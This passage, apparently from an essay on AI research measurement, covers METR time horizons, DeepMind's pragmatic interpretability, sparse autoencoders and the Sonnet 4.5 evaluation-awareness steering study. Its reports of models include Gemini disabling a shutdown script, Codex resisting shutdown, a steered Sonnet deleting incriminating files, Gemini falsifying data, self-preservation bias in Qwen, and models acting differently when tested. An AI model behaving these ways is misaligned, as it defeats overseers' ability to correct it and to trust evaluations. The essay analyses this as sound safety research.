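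Using the measure to forecast requires further assumptions about how horizons will grow and what a very long one would mean. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing screenshots of the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on growth in the measure, takes a tenfold rise per year to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. Kwa notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single parameter for how growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

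### The question that safety decisions need answered

Even a perfectly measured horizon might not give a company the information it needs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy whose conditions do not include task length. Anthropic will treat AI as having dramatically accelerated progress when overall capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

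The horizon's growth rate is relevant to the first condition. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, which means growth became nearly twice as fast, at least on METR's scale. But the growth rate alone doesn't show what caused the change. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to developers spending more on reinforcement learning, and expects it to slow once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of their computing. Kwa writes that converting horizons into a research speed-up would also require knowing how long people spend instructing AI systems, waiting for them and checking their work.

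METR has begun to measure the speed-up more directly. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is closer to the question in Anthropic's policy, but the study covers a single task and compares two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much faster researchers work with AI than without it.

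METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses almost exactly the right question. Its answer is rough because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, while Anthropic had said only that it might be about to. Outsiders are poorly placed to settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By contrast, Nguyen and Fithian could find the flat stretch in the time-horizon data because METR had published the data.

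## Choosing problems in interpretability

Interpretability researchers face Tukey's choice before they measure anything, when they decide what to study. Many have hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, working out exactly what computation a network performs. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this goal as its main aim over the previous year. The team said it now chooses problems for their relevance to the safety of advanced AI and checks its progress on proxy tasks. These are tasks researchers can measure today, chosen because success on them should indicate progress on a goal that cannot yet be measured.

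The team was disappointed with the results of full reverse-engineering, in its own work and elsewhere. It also thought that current models had become more rewarding to study because they show hints of scheming and other worrying behaviour. It still considers reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, but thinks that most newcomers would do more good with the pragmatic approach.

### How the team picks a problem and when it stops

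In a focused project, researchers first explain how the work could make advanced AI safer. They then pick an intermediate goal, which they call a North Star, and a proxy task for it. In the team's example, people want to know whether future models will be aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the aims people intend. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them. The proxy task is to suppress this difference in a current model that shows it.

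The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. If not, they look for another task. This is the problem of construct validity again, applied to research projects. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Other projects begin with curiosity. The researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found. The task can be as simple as predicting how a change to the prompt will alter the model's behaviour. If they can't find one after a real effort, they should move on, although they may extend the period once. The team aims to drop any approach that shows no sign of working within two weeks, but it may try another approach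 to the same problem.

The team tries the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

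### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Much of the team's disappointment came from its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, where most of the a's are zero

Each direction d is a candidate feature, which researchers hope will match a recognisable concept, and a is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises using many features. Researchers could therefore compare autoencoders exactly, by their approximation error at a given number of active features. The team achieved lower errors but could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant for anyone trying to understand a model. In terms of Tukey's stages, the team was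 optimising the technique by a precise criterion before roughly comparing it with its competitors.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, made such a comparison in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that disguise it. They compared classifiers that use autoencoder features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that give each prompt a score w·x + b, where x is the model's activations and the weights w and constant b are learned from labelled examples. They trained both kinds on 4,046 examples, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 model, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new kinds of disguise. They expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because it should pick out the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns.

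Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the classifiers built from autoencoder features. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoders also seem to discard relevant information. Linear probes trained on the autoencoders' approximations of the activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than probes trained on the original activations.

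This was only one task, and the autoencoders indirectly helped the probe. The researchers inspected the autoencoders' features, noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and corrected this before the comparison. Smith and colleagues wrote that the result alone would not have justified a change of direction.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent advantage over simpler methods, even for spotting faults in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers reported that newer autoencoders had lower approximation errors but did not seem to make better classifiers in difficult conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those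 features. Researchers could measure approximation error precisely, but it was a poor guide to whether autoencoders did what they wanted. The DeepMind team now gives autoencoders lower priority and uses them mainly to discover things about a model that nobody had thought to look for.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's leading example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic, whose *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

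Anthropic's researchers then tried to suppress the recognition inside the model. One method was to subtract its activations for "The following is a real scenario" from its activations for "The following is a fictional scenario". The difference, v, is a direction that should represent fictionality. During the tests, the researchers steered the model away from v by replacing each activation x with x − cv, where c sets the strength. They tried 14 directions, four from pairs of prompts and ten from autoencoder features.

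| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Older Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Google DeepMind presents the steering as uncovering a misalignment rate of about 8%, but the system card supports a weaker claim. The 8–9% was the highest result from any direction, and most directions gave 0–5%. With 100 scenarios, a rate of 8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, and picking the highest result exaggerates the rate. If all 14 directions had a true rate of 4% and their results were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one showing 8% or more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Amer, 2026) nevertheless repeats the 8% as the model's more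 believable rate.

DeepMind also wrote that the tests had measured evaluation awareness, not alignment, and that the model had chosen the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of the improvement over earlier models. It found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 intended to deceive anyone, and suggested that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

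The case is also weaker evidence against autoencoders than DeepMind suggests. DeepMind stresses that the best method used a direction from a single pair of prompts. But in a further experiment with longer conversations, an autoencoder feature for "fake or suspicious content" was one of at least two directions that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. Autoencoder features had also shown that the model's internal signs of fakery grew stronger during training.

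Despite these problems, the steered results are more useful than the 0%. The 0% is a fairly precise answer to how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in scenarios it usually recognises as tests, since even with sampling error the rate is probably below 4%. But Anthropic needed to know how the model would behave when it believed a situation was real. The steered results come closer to answering that question. They cannot establish a rate, but they are good enough to show that 0% may be too low.

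The warning holds only if steering removed the model's recognition of tests and little else. Steering with ten random directions of similar strength produced no misbehaviour, so strength alone does not explain the result. But the chosen directions might also represent something related to misbehaviour, or the steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. In one run, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual deliberation. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is also uneven because that model may recognise tests too, and the researchers did not steer it. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training, so the model may behave differently in real work.

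The best support for the method comes from a model whose behaviour researchers already knew. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often during tests than in ordinary use. Steering made it behave during tests as it did in ordinary use. However, a coding habit that researchers trained into a model may be easier to uncover than a disposition that arose by itself.

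### Evaluation awareness since Sonnet 4.5

Research in 2026 made it less clear which way evaluation awareness biases a test. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined runs in which Gemini's reasoning clearly treated a scenario as artificial. Gemini behaved better than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a role-play. In one run it recognised "a classic AI ethics test" but falsified data anyway, calling the scenario "an incredibly clever puzzle". These are correlations, so Gemini's interpretation may not have caused its behaviour. If it did, the rate of misbehaviour in a test may be higher or lower than in real use, and evaluators cannot treat it even as a lower limit.

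Steering can also have unintended effects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model showed self-preservation bias 33.2% of the time. The rate fell to 22.4% and 27.0% when researchers steered the model in two opposite directions, one meant to suppress evaluation awareness and the other to elicit it. The model's results vary a lot, so the drops may be partly due to chance. If they are real, steering probably changed something besides evaluation awareness.

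Evaluators cannot rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning of a model trained to write more type hints in tests. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and the gap was 65 points in a smaller replication. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Anthropic's finding that its Mythos model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns in behavioural audits, usually without mentioning it.

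Awareness of being tested seems to matter more in some models than in others. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned tests much more often than its predecessors, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

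### The case for full understanding

The pragmatic approach soon met opposition. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a researcher at OpenAI, compares partial methods with fixing software by changing settings until it works, which leaves nobody able to tell when the fix will stop working. The researcher expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and so favours knowledge that will still apply when the models change. The essay also argues that when a model's outward behaviour fits several explanations, full understanding could show which is correct, and so reveal, for example, whether the model is scheming.

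The essay argues that ambitious work does get feedback. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small model using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI got these circuits by training new models designed to be easier to interpret. The essay also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

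One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that anyone who settles for less is already being pragmatic. Another defended the ambitious approach, arguing that pragmatic tools are limited in what they can achieve. If developers use an internal warning signal to correct a model, they may train it to hide the signal.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He mainly attributes this to who stays in the field. A newcomer who spends months on a hard problem and realises she has made no progress leaves, while one who picks an easy problem produces results and keeps his funding. The field therefore fills, he argues, with people working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones.

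This selection effect is plausible, and a two-week deadline could strengthen it. DeepMind's rule allows another attempt at the same problem, but a problem that needs a year before anything works would probably be passed over. Wentworth mostly assumes that the easy problems are the wrong ones, and he grants that they could be the right ones under his explanation. He also suggests that researchers flinch from hard problems and rationalise afterwards. This is difficult to test, because he expects anyone who flinches to find another excuse.

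In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact within about ten years. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The rest of his comment criticises researchers who seek only marginal gains in safety, but he added that pragmatic interpretability was not his main target and that he considers it "significantly more principled". He later regretted the word "marginalist", because it conflated work aimed mainly at persuading politicians with engineering that tries to make models safer without a deeper science of intelligence. He still feared that pragmatic interpretability could drift towards persuasion.

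Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal approaches. In its post, the team concedes that undirected research may produce more breakthroughs and that some researchers should pursue it. The team argues that too many already do because they enjoy it, but admits that this is hard to measure.

The Sonnet 4.5 case gives the critics some support. By DeepMind's own account, the work began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. DeepMind attributes his team's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. The case is therefore better evidence for checking a discovery on a concrete task than for starting from one.

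### Which question is the right one?

Both sides could cite Tukey's maxim in their support, although neither does. A defender of ambitious interpretability can say that the right question is how neural networks work. That question is vague, since nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, and the answers so far are rough and cover only small models. On this view, how to suppress one model's recognition that it is being tested is a precise question that may turn out to be the wrong one.

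The DeepMind team can say that the right question is how to make advanced AI safe, which is at least as vague. Partial understanding and imperfect proxy tasks give rough answers to it, while measuring the approximation error of autoencoders gave an exact answer to a less important question. But a proxy task can go wrong in the same way if researchers keep optimising for it after it has stopped tracking its North Star. Amer points out that the team recommends checking for this without explaining how a researcher would notice.

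We can use Tukey's maxim to rank answers once we agree on the right question, but interpretability researchers disagree about the question. Their disagreement depends largely on whether the first dangerous systems will resemble today's models and whether partial understanding will be enough to make those systems safe. The DeepMind team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's models if they arrive soon. A more exact figure for Sonnet 4.5 would not settle either point, because defenders of full understanding doubt that what works on today's models will keep working on later ones.
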